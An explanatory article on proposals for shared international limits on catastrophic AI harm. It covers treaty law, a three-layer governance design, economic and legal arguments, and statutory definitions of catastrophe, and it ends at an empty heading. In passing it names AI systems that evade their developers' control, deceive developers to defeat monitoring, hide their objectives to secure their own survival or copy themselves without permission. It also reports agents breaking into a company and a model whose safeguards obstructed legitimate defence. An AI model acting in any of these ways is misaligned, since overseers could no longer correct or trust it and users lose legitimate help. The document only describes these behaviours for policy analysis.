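# Shared international limits on catastrophic AI harm, with other AI rules left to each country

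## What would be shared, and what would each country decide?

Under proposals for shared international limits on artificial intelligence (AI), governments would jointly adopt a short list of binding rules against harms that could be catastrophic and could spread from one country to others. All participating countries would accept these shared limits, and none could relax them on its own. Each country would set its own AI rules wherever no shared limit applies, a freedom called national discretion.

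A harm belongs on the shared list only if it is both catastrophic and cross-border. Catastrophic harm means very large and hard-to-reverse loss of life, property or human control. Cross-border harm reaches people in countries that did not make or permit the decision causing it. An engineered virus meets both conditions. A faulty diagnostic program in a national health service may injure many patients, but the country that approved the program can also withdraw it, so the rules for such programs are left to that country.

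The best-known appeal for such a list is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Others have tried to work out what the agreement would cover and what it would leave to each country.

### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Most current models learn from data. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of calculations in that process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. It appeals to people who draft rules largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts, long before anyone can test what the finished model can do.

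A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced systems of the day. A treaty that covered "frontier models" without any further test would therefore apply to different models each year, and last year's models would drop out of it without having become any safer.

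An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Once the weights are public, nobody can refuse a user or withdraw the model, as a company can when it keeps the weights on its own servers. A research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), treats the misuse of these models as a shared international concern because the risks spread across borders irreversibly and users can remove the safeguards relatively easily.

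A red line prohibits an AI use, behaviour or capability regardless of its expected benefits. The World Economic Forum, in *AI red lines* (2025), applies the term both to what people do with AI and to what AI systems do autonomously. A red line can therefore restrict users, such as by banning the use of AI to design a pathogen, or restrict what developers may build, such as by banning systems that copy themselves onto other computers without permission.

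A threshold is a measurable level, such as an amount of computing or a test result, at which a duty begins. Crossing one is not necessarily a violation. A developer whose training run passes a compute threshold may only have to register and test the model, whereas no test or licence excuses crossing a red line. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, some people use "capability threshold" to mean a level of ability and the safeguards it calls for, while others mean only the ability. Two governments could therefore sign the same text on capability thresholds but disagree about whether it requires safeguards.

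### Treaties and political commitments

Whether a shared limit would be legally binding depends on the form governments give it. The Department of Justice Canada defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called. A declaration is generally non-binding, and states do not sign or ratify it. According to the glossary of South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, a state consents to a treaty by a formal act such as ratification. The treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force.

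Political commitments do not require these steps, though they can still carry moral or political weight. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises American negotiators on how to distinguish them from binding agreements. In a non-binding text, negotiators should avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", prefer "should" or "intend to", and call the governments "participants" rather than "parties". A document's title alone does not show whether it is binding, since the United States considers some of its memoranda of understanding binding.

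Rules for state conduct in cyberspace are an example of the softer form. In 2015 a UN group of government experts produced eleven voluntary norms, including one against attacking critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly endorsed them. According to an opinion column in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, two rival UN groups reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and a permanent UN mechanism has since taken over the work, but the norms remain non-binding.

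Countries can sometimes withdraw from binding agreements. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains when this is allowed under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that governs how treaties work. A state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, under narrow conditions. Finke suggests that a country outside an AI agreement might create such a change by gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. For an agreement that caps training compute, Finke recommends an exit clause with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier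 data centre has taken so far.

A member cannot loosen a shared limit and stay in the agreement. It may well be able to leave, though, and the other members would then have until the end of the notice period to respond.

### The three-layer design

Daniel Stauffacher (2026) states the proposal most clearly in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper published in July 2026 by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. Stauffacher discloses that he prepared the text with help from Claude, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies that a treaty on frontier AI would affect. He does not specify how much of the wording or argument came from Claude.

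Stauffacher objects that existing efforts try to govern "AI" as a whole, when national systems conflict at only a few points. He also distinguishes three meanings of "sovereign AI": owning data centres, training frontier models at home, and setting one's own rules. He argues that owning data centres is largely compatible with international cooperation, but that the ambition to train frontier models is harder to accommodate, because competition weakens a country's reasons to accept outside constraints on safety. He proposes a three-layer approach, modelled on the treatment of the largest banks after 2008.

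The binding core covers the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It applies only to systems that exceed a training compute threshold, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and have demonstrated capability well beyond the prior state of the art. Read literally, the capability condition would exempt a model that only equals the current leader, however dangerous the leader is, so a treaty would need different wording. Obligations would depend on what a system can do, so the same duties would apply to American, Chinese, European and open models. Stauffacher thinks rivals could accept the core for this reason.

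Stauffacher's next layer is voluntary technical cooperation. It includes shared methods for evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), common formats for reporting incidents, standards for documenting models, and mutual recognition, where one country accepts another's assessment of a product. He expects countries and companies to join because incompatible procedures cost them money.

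Each country would decide everything else, including rules on deployment and content, data localisation (requirements to keep data inside the country), government purchasing and industrial strategy. Stauffacher compares the resulting variety to federalism and sees it as an advantage because countries can learn from one another's results. He also urges governments to resist any later expansion of the shared core beyond its named extreme risks.

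Stauffacher would assign the core to two UN bodies that the General Assembly established in August 2025. Governments would negotiate the treaty in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would review the threshold at fixed intervals. The technical layer would go to the network of national AI safety and security institutes, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards. National governments would run the rest. Stauffacher names no body to inspect developers or act on a breach. He says no such treaty will win broad support unless it also gives poorer countries access to the technology.

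The design has a weakness where the core depends on the technical layer. The core covers a system only if someone has demonstrated its capability, which requires testing, but Stauffacher leaves the shared testing methods voluntary. Two countries could accept the same binding limit, test the same model differently and reach opposite findings on whether the limit applies. The tests on which the core depends would probably have to become binding too, which would make the core somewhat larger than the paper suggests.

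People who favour a narrow shared core do not yet agree on what belongs in it. Stauffacher draws his list from a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank whose president is Sundeep Waslekar. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation's summary, the report names four extreme risks: offensive cyber capabilities, help with biological and chemical weapons, irreversible loss of human control, and large-scale persuasion and manipulation. Stauffacher leaves persuasion out of his core without saying why. A likely reason is that a shared limit on persuasion would bring political speech into the treaty, and he wants to leave rules on content to each country. Waslekar also wants countries to agree on a register of dangerous incidents, while Stauffacher keeps incident reporting voluntary.

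### Three alternatives

One comprehensive global law would cover AI's risks, benefits and everyday regulation together. The closest proposals are framework treaties, which set general duties first and add detail in protocols or annexes. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, outlines one in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, with a political council, a standards and monitoring agency, a joint research laboratory and a way to settle disputes. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), proposes a single instrument that would also cover fair access to AI and the compatibility of national rules. A treaty with a wider scope offers poorer countries more to gain, but it also contains more clauses that any government might object to.

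Purely national regulation is closest to present practice. The Indian Express column contrasts binding, risk-tiered law in the European Union with market-led voluntary measures in the United States and state-directed, sector-by-sector control in China. It also reports that Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser to the US president, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council. Under this approach, no government has to give anything up, but each remains exposed to whatever other countries permit.

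A group of like-minded states could act without waiting for everyone. It might put pressure on outsiders by making access to global markets depend on whether a country's domestic rules meet the global standard, as scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety suggested in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Twenty countries and the European Union signed a call to keep AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body, but the United States, China and India did not. According to The Indian Express, no such regime can succeed without China, whose open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

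The narrow core depends on the large powers accepting shared limits on catastrophic harm even though they refuse them for AI in general. In *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says these powers are beginning to agree on catastrophic risks, citing frontier-risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates and new laws in Brazil and South Korea. Most of this evidence consists of national measures that happen to be similar, which is much weaker than accepting a common obligation. The Centre is also not a detached observer, since it co-hosted the launch of the Strategic Foresight Group's report.

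### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose such a treaty is in force and a company in one member country has just trained a large general-purpose model. The training run exceeded the compute threshold, so the company registers the model with its own government, as IDAIS recommends for models and training runs of this size. One of the shared limits forbids systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, and the model must pass a test for compliance with that limit before release.

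The test measures uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives a person to do something harmful, compared with other available means. Testers recruit volunteers without specialist training and divide them into two groups. One group uses the model and the internet, and the other uses only the internet. Both attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, and the difference between their scores is the uplift. If it exceeds the level set in the treaty, no member country may allow the model's release, even if its ministers believe the medical benefits would outweigh the danger.

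Suppose instead that the model passes, and that the other members accept the result without repeating the test. From here the countries go separate ways:

| Question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Users' conversations must stay on servers inside the country | The company may store them abroad if users consent |
| Copyright | Developers may train on published books without permission | Developers must pay publishers before selling the model |
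| Schools | Teachers may use the model in every classroom | Pupils under fourteen may not use it |

Each country can make these choices without the other's consent, and none of them changes the result of the weapons test. The differences will be tedious for company lawyers, but they don't make people in a third country less safe.

Publishing a model's weights would require a stricter shared test than offering the model as a service, although Stauffacher leaves deployment rules to each country. The volunteers tested a model that still had its safeguards, but anyone who downloads the weights can train those safeguards away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore gives priority to testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. By that standard, the same model could pass as a service on the company's servers and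 fail as a download. If the model passed the stricter test, its home government could still choose whether to allow open release.

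## Why share limits on some harms and not on others?

A government that accepts a shared test of AI models for weapons risks gives up control that it keeps over AI rules for copyright or schools. It needs a good reason to do so, since international rules take years to negotiate and are hard to change. Economists and lawyers developed two such reasons long before frontier AI, mostly in work on local government and pollution. Both support a short list of shared limits, but neither settles exactly which harms the list should include.

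### Four reasons to cooperate

International cooperation is complex and costly, and some AI problems do not need it. To identify those that do, *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assesses nine policy areas by four factors that give states an incentive to act together: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability.

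An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the decision behind it. AI readily produces externalities that cross borders. According to the Hindustan Times column *Why AI needs universal accountability* (2026), a developer may train a system in one country and run it on servers in another, and the effects may appear in a third. Publishing a model's weights can also affect people in other countries.

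Regulatory arbitrage means escaping a strict rule by moving to a place with a looser one. The United Nations University (UNU), in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares it to merchants who avoided a king's port tax by docking a few miles along the coast. Lancieri and colleagues, in *AI regulation*, describe how governments and companies both use regulation strategically to protect their interests. A government may therefore hold back a rule it would otherwise want, because it expects business to go elsewhere.

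The Hindustan Times columnist cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards got in the way, so it switched to an open-source Chinese one. The columnist concludes that users will drift towards the models with the weakest restrictions unless countries share a baseline. The example fits that conclusion awkwardly, because the less restricted model helped the victim. A badly drawn baseline could have deprived Hugging Face of a tool it needed.

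Uneven governance capacity matters because many governments lack the specialists and computers to test a frontier model. A test that several countries trust can protect people whose own governments could not run it. CFG, a Brussels think tank that uses the same four factors, considers uneven capacity a source of systemic vulnerability.

When he opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for interoperability, which means that different countries' rules and technical systems work together. Infobae's *De Estocolmo a Ginebra* (2026) reports his warning that without a common base of rules, the world would get a patchwork that makes AI more expensive to adopt, splits markets and protects nobody.

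Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international action in five of the nine areas: oversight of companies that provide computing power, content provenance (records of where a picture or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and protocols for managing risk. They find lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, records of where training data came from, chip distribution, and bias reduction.

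These results do not match a list of catastrophic harms. Content provenance is among the five strong areas, though a missing label on a synthetic picture rarely endangers a country. This is probably because the four factors measure whether countries gain from any kind of cooperation, including kinds much looser than a binding limit. Countries that want their labels to work abroad can agree on a format and then have little reason to depart from it. A country short of testers needs help more than it needs a prohibition. But where externalities and arbitrage are strong, a voluntary arrangement is likely to fail, because a country can gain by breaking the rule after everyone else has adopted it.

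Several of the five strong areas are ways of finding out what developers are doing, so the paper supports shared testing and incident reporting more directly than it supports any particular red line.

A common rule on bias would probably be vague or unwelcome. Every G20 member endorses fairness in AI, but Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that the European Union applies the principle partly through bans on facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity. A rule precise enough to remove that difference would force at least one of them to give up something it values.

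### The economic argument

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the American economist Wallace Oates studied a similar problem within a single country, asking which tasks a central government should take over from local ones. He showed that when a policy affects only the district that adopts it, and central provision would save no money, people are at least as well off if each district chooses its own level as they would be under any uniform level. This is because people in different places want different things.

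Spillovers can reverse that result. Applied to countries, the argument supports a shared rule when the benefit of counting harm to foreigners is greater than the loss from imposing one rule on countries that want different ones.

In a hypothetical group of ten similar countries, a safeguard for frontier models costs each country that adopts it 10, in any unit of money, and prevents 4 of harm at home and 4 in each of the other nine. A country acting alone would pay 10 to save itself 4, so it declines, even though the safeguard would prevent 40 of harm worldwide. If all ten adopt it, each pays 10, avoids 40 of harm and ends up 30 better off.

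| Countries that adopt the safeguard | Net gain to each adopter | Net gain to each country that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 9 | 26 | 36 |
| 10 | 30 | – |

Even the tenth country has a reason to stay out. Joining the other nine would reduce its net benefit from 36 to 30, because it would give up 10 and gain only 4 in extra protection at home. Every country would lose the same 6 by joining, however many others had already joined. The reason to make the limit binding is that each member would otherwise do better by quietly relaxing it while the others kept to it.

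Once at least three countries adopt the safeguard, they gain even if everyone else stays out, which is encouraging for like-minded states that want to start without the rest. But that result assumes that each country's safeguard prevents a separate share of the harm, and some dangers depend on the least careful country. Suppose that the 40 of protection arrives only if all ten countries adopt the safeguard, because a virus engineered in one would spread to the others. If only nine adopted it, they would each lose 10. The tenth would have no reason to stay out, because joining would bring it a net gain of 30. The obstacle would be doubt about whether the others were complying, so an agreement would depend heavily on verification, the ways countries check each other's compliance.

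Now suppose a rule on what chatbots may say about religion affects only the country that adopts it. Six of the ten countries prefer a strict version and four prefer a lenient one. Each gets 10 from the version it prefers and 6 from the other. If every country chooses for itself, the total is 100. A uniform strict rule reduces the total to 84 and a uniform lenient rule reduces it to 76, and neither makes people in other countries safer.

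The effects of real content rules rarely stay within one country. *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, a Just Security article by Cyrus Hodes (2026), describes the response after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of people). Authorities in Brazil, the European Union and California objected, and xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal. Hodes blames the lack of a coordinated international standard. He has a point, because someone in a permissive country can still make an image of a person in a strict one. But xAI could apply different rules in different countries, which nobody can do with a spreading virus.

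Even a small spillover can change the result for the religion rule. Suppose that each time a lenient country switches to the strict version, each of the other nine countries gains 0.5. Under a uniform strict rule, the four lenient countries would still lose 16 in total from switching, but the spillovers would add up to 18. By Oates's reasoning, the uniform rule would then be better by 2, before counting the burden of negotiating and policing it.

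Spillovers alone would therefore justify quite a long list. The case for keeping the list to catastrophic harms rests on the effort of negotiating, which easily outweighs a small gain, and on the other remedies available for lesser harms, such as compensation after the event. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that the law on liability and compensation for AI harm is still underdeveloped, particularly where the harm crosses borders. For a harm that money can repair, improving that law might be a better use of governments' time than negotiating a treaty. But no developer could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic. Stauffacher expects countries to learn from varied national rules, which also works only if the mistakes are survivable.

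The figure of 4 in the safeguard example depends on how likely people think a disaster is. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a loss of 4,000 by one in a thousand is worth an average of 4 a year to each country. If it lowers the chance by only one in ten thousand, it is worth 0.4 to each country and 4 to all ten together, which is less than the 10 that a single country pays. Two governments could therefore accept Oates's reasoning and still disagree about a shared limit because they disagree about the odds.

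Oates was also writing about a central government that can overrule its districts. Countries have to consent to a shared limit, so each one must expect to gain from it or receive something else in return, even when the limit would benefit the world as a whole. Setting the limit as a minimum can make consent easier to get. Countries can still adopt stricter rules, so the limit constrains only those that would have chosen looser ones.

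### The legal argument

States already have some duty to keep activities on their territory from harming other states. After two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, the International Court of Justice ruled in the Corfu Channel case that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. A related principle, the no-harm rule, requires states to prevent and remedy significant cross-border harm, even when the activity that causes it is lawful. This rule draws heavily on an arbitration over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State.

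The no-harm rule resembles the test for the shared list, since both require serious harm that crosses a border. But the rule applies to "significant" harm, a much lower threshold than catastrophic harm, so a treaty limited to catastrophes would cover only part of what the rule already forbids.

The no-harm rule requires a state to show due diligence, meaning the care that a government can reasonably take in the circumstances, so a state does not break the rule every time something goes wrong. Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, explains that scholars used to regard due diligence as an obligation in itself but now tend to see it as a standard of conduct attached to another obligation, such as protecting the environment or preventing genocide. A lawyer who accuses a government of carelessness about AI must therefore first name the obligation that required it to take care. The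 no-harm rule is the obvious candidate, though lawyers dispute whether such general principles apply automatically to every kind of activity.

Talita Dias (2025) writes in the Just Security article *Governing AI Agents Globally* that international law arguably requires states to take care when they allow people to develop or deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on their territory. A state would have to try to prevent or mitigate the harm those agents might do to other states, and to companies and individuals abroad.

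Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Such efforts have plenty to add, because the existing duty requires a government to take care but doesn't specify how much. For a country with a frontier developer, reasonable care might mean testing models before release and warning other countries about serious incidents. A government that did neither could still argue that no rule required it to. What counts as reasonable also depends partly on a government's means, so a poor country that hosts a large data centre may be held to a lower standard than a rich one, even though an accident there could be just as bad.

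The legal argument is strongest against the objection that shared limits take away sovereignty. If a state never had the right to let serious harm cross its borders, a treaty that forbids it takes away less freedom than it seems to. The argument is weaker when the danger is uncertain. Albania was responsible because it must have known about the mines, but nobody can yet show how likely an AI catastrophe is. *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*, a 2026 column in El Espectador, responds to this problem with the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying effective measures. The principle appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, but lawyers disagree about how far it binds states even on environmental questions.

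In Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* (2024), Dias and Rashmin Sagoo describe human rights law as a common denominator that all states have accepted, although the exact scope of each right varies with a country's social, cultural and political conditions. That flexibility suits privacy or speech, but it would make a limit on weapons development ineffective, because a developer could move to the country with the loosest interpretation.

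### The drawbacks of central institutions

Even a well-justified rule can do harm if the institution in charge of it works badly. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) look for lessons in the history of trade, climate and other international regimes. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Shared limits do not strictly need a single institution, since several bodies could apply the same rule. But somebody has to update the rule and settle disputes about it, so most of the paper's warnings about centralisation still apply.

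Cihon and colleagues see some benefits in centralisation. A central body can avoid duplicated work and spare poorer countries the expense of following many separate forums. They suggest such a body could cover a subset of linked, high-risk issues, such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare and very advanced AI, which is close to the idea of a short shared list. They also warn that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than having none.

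The most familiar complaint about international negotiations is that they are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A short list of shared limits gives negotiators less to argue about, but the trade figures do not show how much time that would save, because the Uruguay Round had many more subjects as well as many more parties. Cihon and colleagues expect talks to be especially hard when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or know far more. Both are true of AI, and shortening the list would not change that.

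Limiting an agreement to fewer parties might help more. Roberts and colleagues observe that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is so concentrated that an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States may be enough to reduce the main risks, leaving aside whether other countries would see it as legitimate. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, thinks comprehensive regulation could take years and that emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground for now.

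Treaties also tend to become less strict as they gain members. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected opposition in the US Senate, so they chose national pledges with few legal obligations, which the president could accept without the Senate's approval. A short list of shared limits should ease this problem, because a government that would refuse strict duties on AI in general may accept them for a few dangers.

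Catastrophic AI harms are closest to national security, where powerful states have been least willing to accept rules. Cihon and colleagues give anti-personnel mines and cyberwarfare as examples. Roberts and colleagues add that states see AI as a source of competitive advantage, and that mistrust is worst over the most advanced models and between the United States and China. They would rather strengthen existing institutions than create an ambitious new one. Even a short list of shared limits still includes the rules that governments fear most, because it leaves out only those they find annoying.

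Past experience is somewhat more hopeful. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues that states almost never start with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they began with narrow, practical steps to reduce risk and built on them later. That history supports starting with a narrow list of limits, but it also suggests that the list may not stay narrow, as Stauffacher wants it to.

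A short list does little to solve the problem of rigidity and might even make it worse, because a treaty that names four dangers does not cover a fifth. Cihon and colleagues suggest renegotiating periodically, expanding in modules, basing rules on broad principles, and using sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless the parties renew it. Some of these fit badly with shared limits. Adding modules would lengthen the list, and a sunset clause could end a limit that no member was supposed to relax.

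Regulatory capture, where an institution comes to serve those it regulates, would also remain a danger. A central body gives lobbyists a single target. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a body with such a specialised job would rely on them for much of its expertise. Splitting the work among many institutions might not prevent capture, since large companies and powerful states can afford to send people to every meeting.

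A short list limits the damage if the institution fails. Cihon and colleagues worry about relying on one institution for many issues. If a treaty on catastrophic harm collapsed, national laws on privacy and copyright would still apply, though a public failure might discourage the next attempt.

Narrow limits can also create problems. Cihon and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of the chemicals it restricted. Hydrofluorocarbons do not deplete the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and the parties took decades to agree to reduce them. A treaty that limited only training compute could similarly push developers towards methods that use less compute but are no safer.

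The shared rules might also affect more than they formally cover. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. If an AI treaty became equally powerful, governments might drop national rules that it allowed.

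## How bad must a harm be to count as catastrophic?

To keep the shared list short, countries need a way to distinguish catastrophes from harms that one country can absorb or one company can pay for. Legislators in California and New York set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI sets it in the thousands, and the European Union gives no figure. None of them wrote their definition for a treaty, and the definitions leave out much of what makes a harm a concern for other countries.

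### The definitions in use

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has the most exact definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

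- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Size alone is therefore not enough, since a model could contribute to a thousand deaths in some other way and fall outside the definition. The law also excludes information already available elsewhere in similar form, and lawful activity of the federal government. A treaty could hardly copy the government exclusion, because each member could then exempt its own armed forces by making their actions lawful under domestic law.

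An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 casualties rather than 50, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The findings at the start of the bill don't explain either number.

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity. In March 2026 she signed amendments that align the act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's two figures and three causes, and does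 not count a fall in share value as lost property.

The amendments halved the casualty threshold but also removed the ban on deployment, so developers mainly have to publish their safety procedures, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. A legislature can accept a low threshold when crossing it only leads to duties like these. Governments would probably insist on a higher one if crossing it stopped a model's release in every member country.

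The European Union regulates "systemic risk" instead. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale among the businesses that build on a model. The examples in the EU AI Act's *Recital 110* range from major accidents to the spread of discriminatory content. A treaty that borrowed this definition would cover many of the content rules that Stauffacher wants to leave to each country.

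Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to keeping systemic risks "acceptable". Each company must write and justify its own tiered criteria for what is acceptable, so the threshold can differ between companies.

Company frameworks use much larger numbers than the American laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples and counted only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it.

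| Definition | People | Money | Cause | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | One of three kinds of model behaviour, in a single incident | "Foreseeable and material", no figure |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California; share values do not count | Same as California | Same as California |
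| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Capabilities specific to the most advanced models | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company sets its criteria | Each company sets its criteria | Systemic risk as in the Act | Each company justifies what it accepts |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks | Plausible, no figure |

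All five concern possible harm, so a developer can have duties before anyone has been hurt, but none contains a probability. OpenAI's dollar figure is at least 200 times California's.

Another approach is to list the events that count, without setting a minimum toll. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy article suggests a common definition of a critical incident that would include theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and a significant loss of control. California and New York already take a similar approach to incident reports. Developers there must report a loss of control that injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives them to defeat monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the EU Act, a single death is enough for a "serious incident". Low triggers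 make sense for reports because governments want to learn of problems while they are small. But these triggers are little help in deciding which harms would justify a binding limit on every country.

### What a death count leaves out

Suppose faulty medical software kills 10,000 patients in one country over ten years, and an engineered virus kills 10,000 people in twenty countries in a month. A death count doesn't distinguish between these harms, even though the first country could have withdrawn the software after a hundred deaths, while most of the countries the virus reached had no time to prepare.

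Irreversibility is part of the difference. Every death is irreversible, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone can stop the process causing the deaths and restore what it damaged. Nobody can do that for a virus or a set of published weights. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, treats "large-scale, irreversible societal harms" as the reason for having red lines. Its paper *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London in December 2025. Some of the cases discussed involve no deaths at first, such as a system that hides its objectives and secures its own survival. A threshold based on casualties would not cover such a system until correcting it had become very difficult.

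A harm's spread across borders is easier to define in law. EU legislators defined a "widespread infringement" as a breach of EU law that harms people in at least two member states besides the one where it began, or that the same operator commits in at least three at once. A treaty could count countries in the same way, but it would also have to account for whether those countries had permitted the activity. If thirty countries each approve the same product and it fails in all of them, the harm is widespread, but each country had a chance to refuse the product.

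How fast a harm spreads matters only relative to how fast people can respond. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York's limit is 72 hours. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the number of infected computers doubles every day, it grows eightfold in 72 hours and almost 33,000-fold in 15 days, so a report that meets California's deadline could arrive long after anyone could contain the damage. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this helps only if the developer recognises the danger.

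A test based on speed favours sudden disasters over slow ones. Participants in the London discussion worried about psychological harm to children, which may take years to appear and is hard to trace to a particular system. Several argued that waiting for "quantifiable evidence" could mean never acting. That is a good reason for a national regulator to act early, but a weaker one for a shared limit, because a country can usually protect its own children without waiting for others. Companies may, however, threaten to withdraw their services if it does.

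The last two criteria are whether the victims consented to the risk and whether they can be compensated. People who board a driverless train have accepted some risk under safety rules that their own government made, while people who catch a virus from a foreign laboratory have not accepted any and cannot vote out the officials who licensed the laboratory. Compensation is the usual remedy for lesser harms, but it works only if someone can pay. None of the definitions in the table includes either criterion.

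Whether a loss is repairable also depends on who suffers it. A large economy can recover quickly from a billion-dollar loss, but that sum is more than the yearly output of several Pacific island states. An AI-enabled attack that destroyed half of Tuvalu's economy would fall far below California's billion-dollar threshold. A treaty could cover such cases by also measuring losses as a share of the affected country's output, and small countries would have good reason to demand this before signing.

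Requiring a harm to meet every criterion would probably make the list too short. An attack that destroyed a continent's power stations would be catastrophic even though engineers could eventually rebuild them. A more workable definition might require a harm to be large, to cross borders, and to be either irreversible or too fast for any effective response. Consent and compensation would help with doubtful cases. The measure of scale would have to include loss of human control as well as casualties and financial losses, or the definition would miss a system that nobody could shut down but that had not yet killed anyone.

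### Two borderline cases

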